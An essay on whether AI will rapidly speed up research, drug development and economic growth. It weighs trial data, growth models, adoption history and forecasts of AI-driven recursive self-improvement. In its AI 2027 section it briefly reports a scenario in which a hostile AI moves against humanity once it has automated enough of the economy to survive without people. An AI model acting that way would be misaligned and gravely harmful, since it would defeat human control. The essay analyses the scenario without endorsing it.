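As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. The history of CRISPR shows how much work can follow a discovery. Researchers described its unusual repeated DNA in 1987, showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses, and turned it into an editing tool in 2012. Regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. Agents that search databases might have shortened the first twenty years considerably, since part of the work was recognising viral DNA among the repeats. They could have done less to shorten the last eleven, when people had to make the treatment safe and test it on patients.

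AI help also doesn't automatically make someone good at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet-only group, though that difference could also be due to chance.

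The trial used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's, and an experienced biologist might have used them better. So few people finished the whole set that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it is a reason not to infer laboratory skill from a model's exam results.

### Laboratories without people at the bench

Robots could remove part of this obstacle. Szymanski and colleagues described one attempt in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program used X-ray measurements to identify the resulting materials. The paper reports that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

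In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software had assumed. The robots worked quickly, but their speed was of little use without a reliable way to identify what they had made.

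Automation works better when a machine can measure success directly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. A robotic laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent. The reactions were small and could run side by side, which made the problem similar to those AI solves in software. Experiments on ageing in mice are different because researchers have to wait for the mice to age.

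### Drugs designed with AI

AI-discovered drugs have had mixed results in clinical trials, which are the hardest test. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with a much lower usual rate for the industry. About 40 percent had succeeded in phase II, which tests whether a drug works. This is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small.

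This pattern fits the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. Chemists have plenty of data on which molecules dissolve, reach the right tissue or poison the liver, so AI can learn to design molecules that do well on these measures. It is much harder to learn from existing data whether blocking a certain protein will help people with a certain disease, and a molecule that acts on the wrong protein will fail however well it is designed.

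One of the more encouraging cases is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of the drug with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was small, so larger ones are still needed to show whether the drug works.

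AI shortened the early part of Insilico's project, which was already shorter than the testing that followed. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a molecule ready for further testing, then almost four more years to reach the phase II results.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two large phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulation of molecules as well as machine learning, so how much AI contributed depends on how AI is defined.

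### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there are already signs of this. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is enough time to do about 18 percent more work.

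About 41 percent of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's early trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. Scientists' answers to the backlog question may be less prone to this error, because they can list the ideas still waiting for an experiment. But the list could also grow because AI suggests many hypotheses that aren't worth testing.

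### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with six spent on trials and four on everything from the first idea to the design of the drug. If AI can't shorten the trials, the project will still take at least six years. Under Amdahl's law, human judgement limits the speed-up from a team of AI agents in the same way.

| The other four years shrink to | The six years of trials shrink to | Whole project | Speed-up |
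|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 1.25× |
| nothing | 6 years | 6 years | 1.67× |
| nothing | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3× |
| 5 months | 7 months | 1 year | 10× |
| nothing | 1 year | 1 year | 10× |

If nobody can shorten the trials, instant thinking would make the project only 1.67 times as fast. Halving the time the trials take as well would make it 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires the trials to take a year or less.

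More effective drugs could shorten some clinical trials, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. A drug that is twice as effective needs only about a quarter as many patients, so researchers can recruit them sooner. Safety testing is harder to speed up. However capable the drug's designer is, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A trial of a treatment meant to prevent dementia ten years from now may also have to run for much of that time, unless a blood test or scan can reliably show sooner whether the treatment works.

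### Could biology move ten times as fast?

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so today's modest gains in the laboratory don't refute the forecast.

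Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, which is one reason he forecast a tenfold speedup instead of a hundredfold one. But he argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. When a treatment works very well, as the first Covid-19 vaccines did, regulators can approve it within a year. AI could also invent better instruments and methods that speed up everyone's experiments.

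The table above doesn't settle the matter, because a field can speed up by running more projects at once. Suppose that from now on scientists start ten times as many projects as before and need no time at all to design them. Progress continues at the old pace until the first new trials finish, and then becomes ten times as fast. Measured in years of progress at the old pace, the result is:

| Length of trials | Progress after 5 years | Progress after 10 years |
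|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5 years | 46 years |
| 3 years | 23 years | 73 years |
| 1 year | 41 years | 91 years |

On these assumptions, fifty years of medical progress can't happen in five years, even if each trial takes only one year. It is possible in ten years if trials take half as long as they do now, and nearly possible if they don't get any shorter.

The difficult assumption is that hospitals could run ten times as many trials. Better drugs would reduce the number of trials and patients needed. Jayatunga and colleagues calculated that if AI-discovered drugs kept succeeding at their early rates, a drug's chance of passing all its trials would roughly double. Ten times as many successful drugs would then require five times as many trials. If the drugs were also twice as effective, and each trial needed a quarter of the patients, the total number of patients would rise by only about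 25 percent. Those are two large assumptions, and AI-designed drugs have had only ordinary results in phase II, which don't yet support them.

Running projects side by side also helps less when each depends on the last. In a century, scientists could complete ten ten-year projects in sequence, using each result to plan the next. Even if each project took only three years, they could fit just three into a decade. To match the century's progress, AI would have to learn more from each trial, or from cells, animals and simulations before the trial begins. A tenfold speed-up therefore looks more plausible for basic biology, where many experiments take days or weeks, than for treatments of slow diseases such as Alzheimer's.

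## Would faster research transform the economy?

Faster research alone would probably not transform the economy within a few years. A discovery raises output only once people have built something with it and put it to use. The economy could grow faster than it ever has if AI also did most of its ordinary work, including physical work. The main dispute is over how long it would take to automate the last tasks.

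### How fast is transformative?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. For a century of that growth to happen in a decade, income would have to grow by about 22 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Example |
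|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | American income per person since 1870 |
| 12% | 6 years | The fastest growth of East Asian economies in the 20th century |
| 22% | 3.5 years | A century of growth in a decade |
| 30% | 2.6 years | A common threshold for "explosive" growth |

Research could in principle produce such growth. The talk *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) traces long-run growth to new ideas, because any number of people can use an idea at once, while a laptop serves one person at a time. If ideas account for all of the 2 percent annual growth, ten times as many useful ideas a year would raise it to about 22 percent. Companies would also have to build factories and train staff ten times as fast.

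Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, would not capture some of the benefits of faster research. A cheap drug that gave everyone ten more healthy years would barely raise GDP, though many people would value those years more than a higher income.

### Growth that sped up for thousands of years

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they put in the title of their paper. That day has passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

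Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. Kremer found that for most of history the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

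In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson described a similar record as a series of jumps. By his estimate, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully replaced farming as the source of growth. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but two jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

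David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, though Roodman did not treat this as a literal forecast. Figures for ancient output are mostly guesswork, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicted.

The acceleration ended in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, and therefore more inventors. American growth stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Jones thinks these inventions may have been just enough to keep growth from slowing as ideas became harder to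 find, and AI could turn out to have the same effect.

### Workers that a company can build

AI could restore the old feedback loop because companies can spend what AI workers earn on more AI workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as capital that takes over tasks from people one after another. While some tasks still need people, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do everything, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and the economy grows at this rate:

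growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

In the United States, companies and governments reinvest roughly 20 percent of output, the economy produces about 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, and capital loses about 5 percent of its value annually. With those values, the formula gives growth of 3 percent. To reach 22 percent, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.35 a year, or $2.10 if capital lost 20 percent of its value annually, as fast-ageing chips might. Growth that fast therefore requires AI workers to be cheap as well as capable. If AI researchers also kept raising the output per dollar of capital, growth would be hyperbolic.

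In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found growth above 30 percent a year plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. They thought high confidence was unwarranted because regulation or physical bottlenecks might prevent such growth.

Epoch AI simulated this loop in *GATE* (2025). Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which determines how much work AI can do and how many AI workers there are. Their output then pays for more chips and research. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results with frictions such as investor uncertainty and displaced workers who never find other work. In these simulations, world output still grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

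The default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model seem to produce growth that is far too fast. They put world growth at 23 percent in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, while actual growth has been about 3 percent a year. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that the model produces unrealistic results, including one in which the world immediately devotes 20 percent of its output to AI investment. By comparison, the $828 billion that five technology companies may spend on infrastructure this year is less than 1 percent of world output.

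Two assumptions help explain the gap. In GATE's default version, a single planner who knows how AI will develop makes every investment decision, so nobody waits to see whether AI pays off. The simulation also lets AI replace people in every job without needing robots or other equipment. But it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would add to growth. GATE is therefore more useful for showing what follows from near-complete automation than for predicting when it will happen.

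### Weak links

Free architectural drawings would not build many more houses, because builders would still have to lay the bricks. Jones calls such remaining tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI did some of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

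Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is now between tasks instead of between researchers and computing power.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005× | 1.009× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11× | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Half | 1.19× | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
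| 95% | 2.1× | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent, and making half of the economy's work free would only double it. In Jones's newer article, making half of all inputs free raises output by just 19 percent, which matches a σ of 0.2.

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on σ, and economists have not agreed on its value. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 but note that estimates fall both below and above 1, and that the weak-links argument no longer applies above 1. In an example from *Comment on Barnett 2025*, if AI made the remote workforce a thousand times larger, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

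The formula also assumes that the people and machines AI replaces do nothing else. Suppose half of the economy's work became free, and the people and machines that used to do it moved to the other half and were equally productive there. With a σ of 0.5, output would then quadruple instead of doubling, and with a σ of 0.2, it would rise 2.4-fold instead of by 19 percent. Accountants can't quickly become nurses, so the real gain would probably fall in between and grow as people retrained.

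Over longer periods, AI can also automate the weak links. Jones and Tonetti simulated this process, including the effect of automation on research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In an updated version in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

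The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth above 4 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early. The slow simulation relies on a weak measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had done in each year, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

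Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) challenges a more basic assumption of Jones's, that the number of tasks left to people will shrink gradually, as it has for a century, with the hardest taking a very long time to automate. Engineers had to design most earlier machines for particular jobs, but a sufficiently general AI might learn many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. Bayesian Investor therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

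The historical pattern seems a poor guide to office work, because one AI model already writes code, drafts contracts and analyses data. It is a better guide to physical work, where companies have to build, buy and maintain a machine for every worker they replace. If physical tasks remain scarce while AI does everything else, the table's middle rows are more relevant than the last row.

### How much of the growth would come from research

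Published forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He assumes that the gain is limited by the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains. At the high end, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) cites a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which AI can do all human work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent.

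Korinek and colleagues put such differences into one framework, with three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other effects by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in office and professional jobs falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

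In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Even then, annual growth stays below the 22 percent needed to fit a century of economic growth into a decade. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could raise growth considerably.

In all three scenarios, faster discovery adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. Research still depends on physical tasks, and a few years of extra ideas add little to the stock that people have built up over centuries. Nearly all of the growth comes from AI doing existing work.

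The paper says its estimate of the research effect is probably too low, because its economic model leaves out some of the ways research leads to further automation. For example, if AI research produces an AI model that can do twice as many office jobs, part of the gain from automating those jobs comes from the research. Faster AI research could change the economy sooner than faster research on drugs or materials, because companies can start using a better AI model as soon as its developer releases it.

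### Signs of an economic singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) tested whether computing was about to cause explosive growth. If it was, productivity growth should be accelerating, capital owners should be receiving a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests were negative, and the trends that pointed towards a singularity were slow enough to put it many decades away.

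Newer figures are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. Most of that rise came before companies used generative AI, so AI can't have caused much of it. Growth in income per person was still close to its 2 percent trend in the chart Jones presented in May 2026.

Computers' share of the economy has mostly fallen, whereas a singularity would need it to rise. In his 2025 talk, Jones said that payments for computers rose to about 3 percent of GDP during the 1990s and then fell to 2 percent, because prices dropped faster than use increased. AI spending may now be reversing this. This year's $828 billion equals about 2.6 percent of American GDP, although companies spend part of it abroad. But the investment boom reflects what companies expect from AI, and those expectations can only be checked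 against later output.

GDP statistics may also miss part of the change. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 estimate that American growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the statistics leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada found that the American AI sector was growing by about 2,000 percent a year, but that this growth mostly did not show up in GDP.

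A correction of 0.3 points still leaves growth near its historical range. Acceleration within the AI industry is still possible, because one company's revenue can pay for more chips and data without visibly affecting the wider economy, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

### How many people and companies use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

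Epoch AI's survey of 1,106 employed adults suggests that some of this use is already replacing human work. One in five said AI now did tasks they had previously given to a colleague or contractor.

These figures are compatible with a small gain in productivity. Suppose the 16 percent who use AI daily get 10 percent more done, and the 37 percent who use it less often get 1 percent more done. Output per worker would rise by about 2 percent. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about half a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in the economy can easily hide.

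Korinek and colleagues likewise find that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been muted, even though its use has grown rapidly. They offer two explanations, both consistent with current data: AI's economic effects may stay small, or a much larger change may have only just begun.

### Why electricity took forty years

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products built on them, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products into everyday use. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but to use the resulting products, a hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

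Electricity is their main example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced a central steam engine with one large motor that drove the same belts and shafts. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. By about 1920 electricity supplied half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the next decade.

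Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Companies first spend time and money on training, software and new ways of working, which reduces measured productivity, and the gains come later. The International Center for Law & Economics applies the idea to AI, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* also predicts that lasting effects will take years to appear in the data. Weak productivity growth is therefore compatible with large future gains, but the theory is hard to test because a technology that never raises productivity looks the same at first.

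Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI might be a normal technology in this sense, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that slow change can still be large. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive.

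### Would more capable AI spread faster?

Slow adoption so far is only weak evidence about how companies would adopt far more capable systems, because they could not adopt abilities that did not yet exist. The best AI agent's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41 percent in the thirteen months to November 2026, although at that rate someone still has to check every result. A manager who decided in 2025 that AI could not do such work was right at the time, and surveys will take a while to reflect the improvement.

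AI also differs from electricity in ways that should speed up its spread. An AI agent can help a company adapt to it by rewriting old software, connecting databases and teaching staff, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. The closer AI comes to working like a new employee, the less a company has to reorganise to use it. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, much faster than the price of electricity ever fell.

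Anthropic shows how quickly a willing company can change. Within about 16 months of Claude Code's release, Claude was writing most of the code the company merged. But Anthropic makes the tool, employs people who are unusually keen to use it and can test most code automatically, advantages that a bank or hospital doesn't have.

Some causes of delay will remain however capable AI becomes. Laws may require a human doctor, lawyer or pilot. Insurers want a record of accidents before they set a price, and workers may resist being replaced. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Driverless vehicles completed a long desert race in 2005, yet more than twenty years later most people still drive themselves. For much of that time the technology was not good enough, so the example shows both slow adoption and the difficulty of removing the last weak links.

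Adoption is therefore likely to become much faster in work that people do on computers and that companies can easily check. It should stay slower where mistakes can kill, where the law requires a person, or where AI needs a new machine for every job. If weak AI was the main obstacle, the share of companies telling McKinsey that AI has affected their profits should soon rise well above 37 percent, because agents can now complete whole projects. If the share stays flat for several more years while the models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much stronger.

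## Would the changes come at once, in a series, or gradually?

Even if AI research speeds up abruptly, changes in other fields would probably come one after another, because fields differ in how long it takes to test a discovery and put it to use. The changes would come at once only if AI also shortened most of those delays. If companies and governments could adopt only a few new technologies at a time, however many AI produced, the result would feel like ordinary technical change.

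Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often make together. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, unlike electricity and the internet, which took decades. Anyone who expects a single burst of change has to accept all three, but someone could accept the first and reject the third.

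### AI research first, and the rest soon after

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030. He thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He thinks such AI would fit so much progress into a single year that AI would soon match the best human experts in every field, plausibly as early as 2027.

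Patel starts with evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, including METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. These figures are what the agents cost to run, so they are weak evidence of how much more research got done.

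AI's progress in mathematics did more to change Patel's mind. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could barely solve a high-school competition problem, and in 2025 it could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

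In an essay Patel quotes, Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, so inventing group theory mattered more than solving any one problem. AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain it. Deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years with little new theory. An AI that works through thousands of well-defined problems and borrows ideas from neighbouring fields could be more valuable to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

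Patel's example is the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already noticed that attention, the mechanism it uses to pass information across long texts, was useful. If so, a tireless searcher might have found it sooner. But the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a small test in 2015 might not have singled it out from hundreds of other combinations.

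The comparison with mathematics is weakest when failures are expensive. OpenAI could let its AI fail on more than nine in ten open problems because each failure cost little, and small training experiments are cheap too. But a method that works only at full scale may take a training run of several months to test, and no company could afford nine such failures for every success. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that researchers can recognise in small experiments.

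### How narrow gains could become general

Many readers objected that AI research is less like mathematics than Patel thinks. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, takes up a comment by Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work in AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel offers several measures that don't depend on any particular training method:

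- how well a model predicts text it has never seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- how soon it could work out general relativity after learning only from texts written before 1700

Patel also points out that learning methods tend to spread beyond their first use. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. Developers tested the first reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use such models for many other kinds of work. If AI researchers found more methods like these, advances in AI research would lead to advances in almost every other field.

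Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating more of it with AI, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in law or medicine. However, the study covers only the first stage of training. Later stages still seem to need experts from outside AI research, such as the former bankers OpenAI has reportedly paid.

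Patel expects automated research to compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, about six years' worth, into one year. Forethought gave a 60 percent chance of at least three years of progress in one year and a 20 percent chance of at least ten, so Patel's expectation is bold but not extreme. That much progress would still not guarantee superhuman ability at everything. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job, and another jump of the same size could leave different gaps.

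### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known scenario in which the changes come in a burst is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the scenario, a hostile AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Humanity starts colonising space around the same time. Even in this scenario, an economy that can run without people comes two or three years after superintelligence.

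The forecast dates have changed several times. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the intelligence explosion somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, they thought 75 percent was a better estimate.

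The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human research team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028.

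They reached this forecast partly by extending several recent trends:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
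| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on about a year of data from one company. The February date moves later when the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May. However, several of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

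Even if that date is right, the rest of the burst needs separate evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Going from there to expert ability in every field may depend on collecting data outside AI research. METR's report doesn't address that step, so people who already expected AI to stall there have no reason to change their minds.

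In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (October 2026) suggests that AI researchers may expect too much because they see models improving very quickly at the engineering that takes up much of their day. Lambert agrees that models will be superhuman at running large numbers of chips within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

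### One change after another

Genewein and colleagues think the changes may be better described as a series. In their view, the pace of progress in any field depends on how fast AI adds research effort and how fast the effort needed for each further advance grows. Suppose AI raises research effort by 50 percent a year in two fields, while the effort needed for each advance grows by 20 percent a year in one and 60 percent in the other. After ten years, the first field moves about nine times as fast as it did at the start, and the second about half as fast. A modest difference in how quickly advances get harder, which is hard to measure early on, therefore becomes a large difference in pace.

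Fields also differ in how long their experiments take, so mathematics would give way before medicine even if AI's abilities rose evenly.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the best-known argument that the changes would come in a rapid series. They estimate that AI's research capacity grows more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Total research effort should therefore rise extremely fast once AI contributes as much as people do. They think this could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, even with diminishing returns.

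To show what such fast progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. People would land on the moon in 1929. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to eight months. If human decisions had to keep the same pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would become 31 hours. They worry less about any single invention than about the number of serious decisions people would face close together, on matters such as new weapons, the concentration of power and the moral status of digital minds.

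The thought experiment speeds up everything by the same factor, which keeps the inventions in order and shortens the gaps between them proportionally. A real acceleration would be uneven. Software might advance a hundred times as fast and treatments for slowly progressing diseases only twice as fast, so inventions that once came decades apart could arrive together, and others could arrive in the opposite order.

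### The same ability at falling prices

A new AI ability can also cause several changes as it becomes cheaper. At first, perhaps only governments and the largest companies can afford it. As the price falls, universities, small firms and finally individuals can use it, and each group may use it differently.

For work that costs $1 billion today, the table compares the fourfold yearly fall in computing cost that Genewein and colleagues estimate with the 13-fold fall in prices that Epoch AI measured:

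| Cost | Who might pay for it | Fourfold fall each year | 13-fold fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | A government or very large company | Today | Today |
| $10 million | A large university or hospital | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| $244,000 | A small company or research group | 6 years | 3.2 years |
| $954 | One person | 10 years | 5.4 years |

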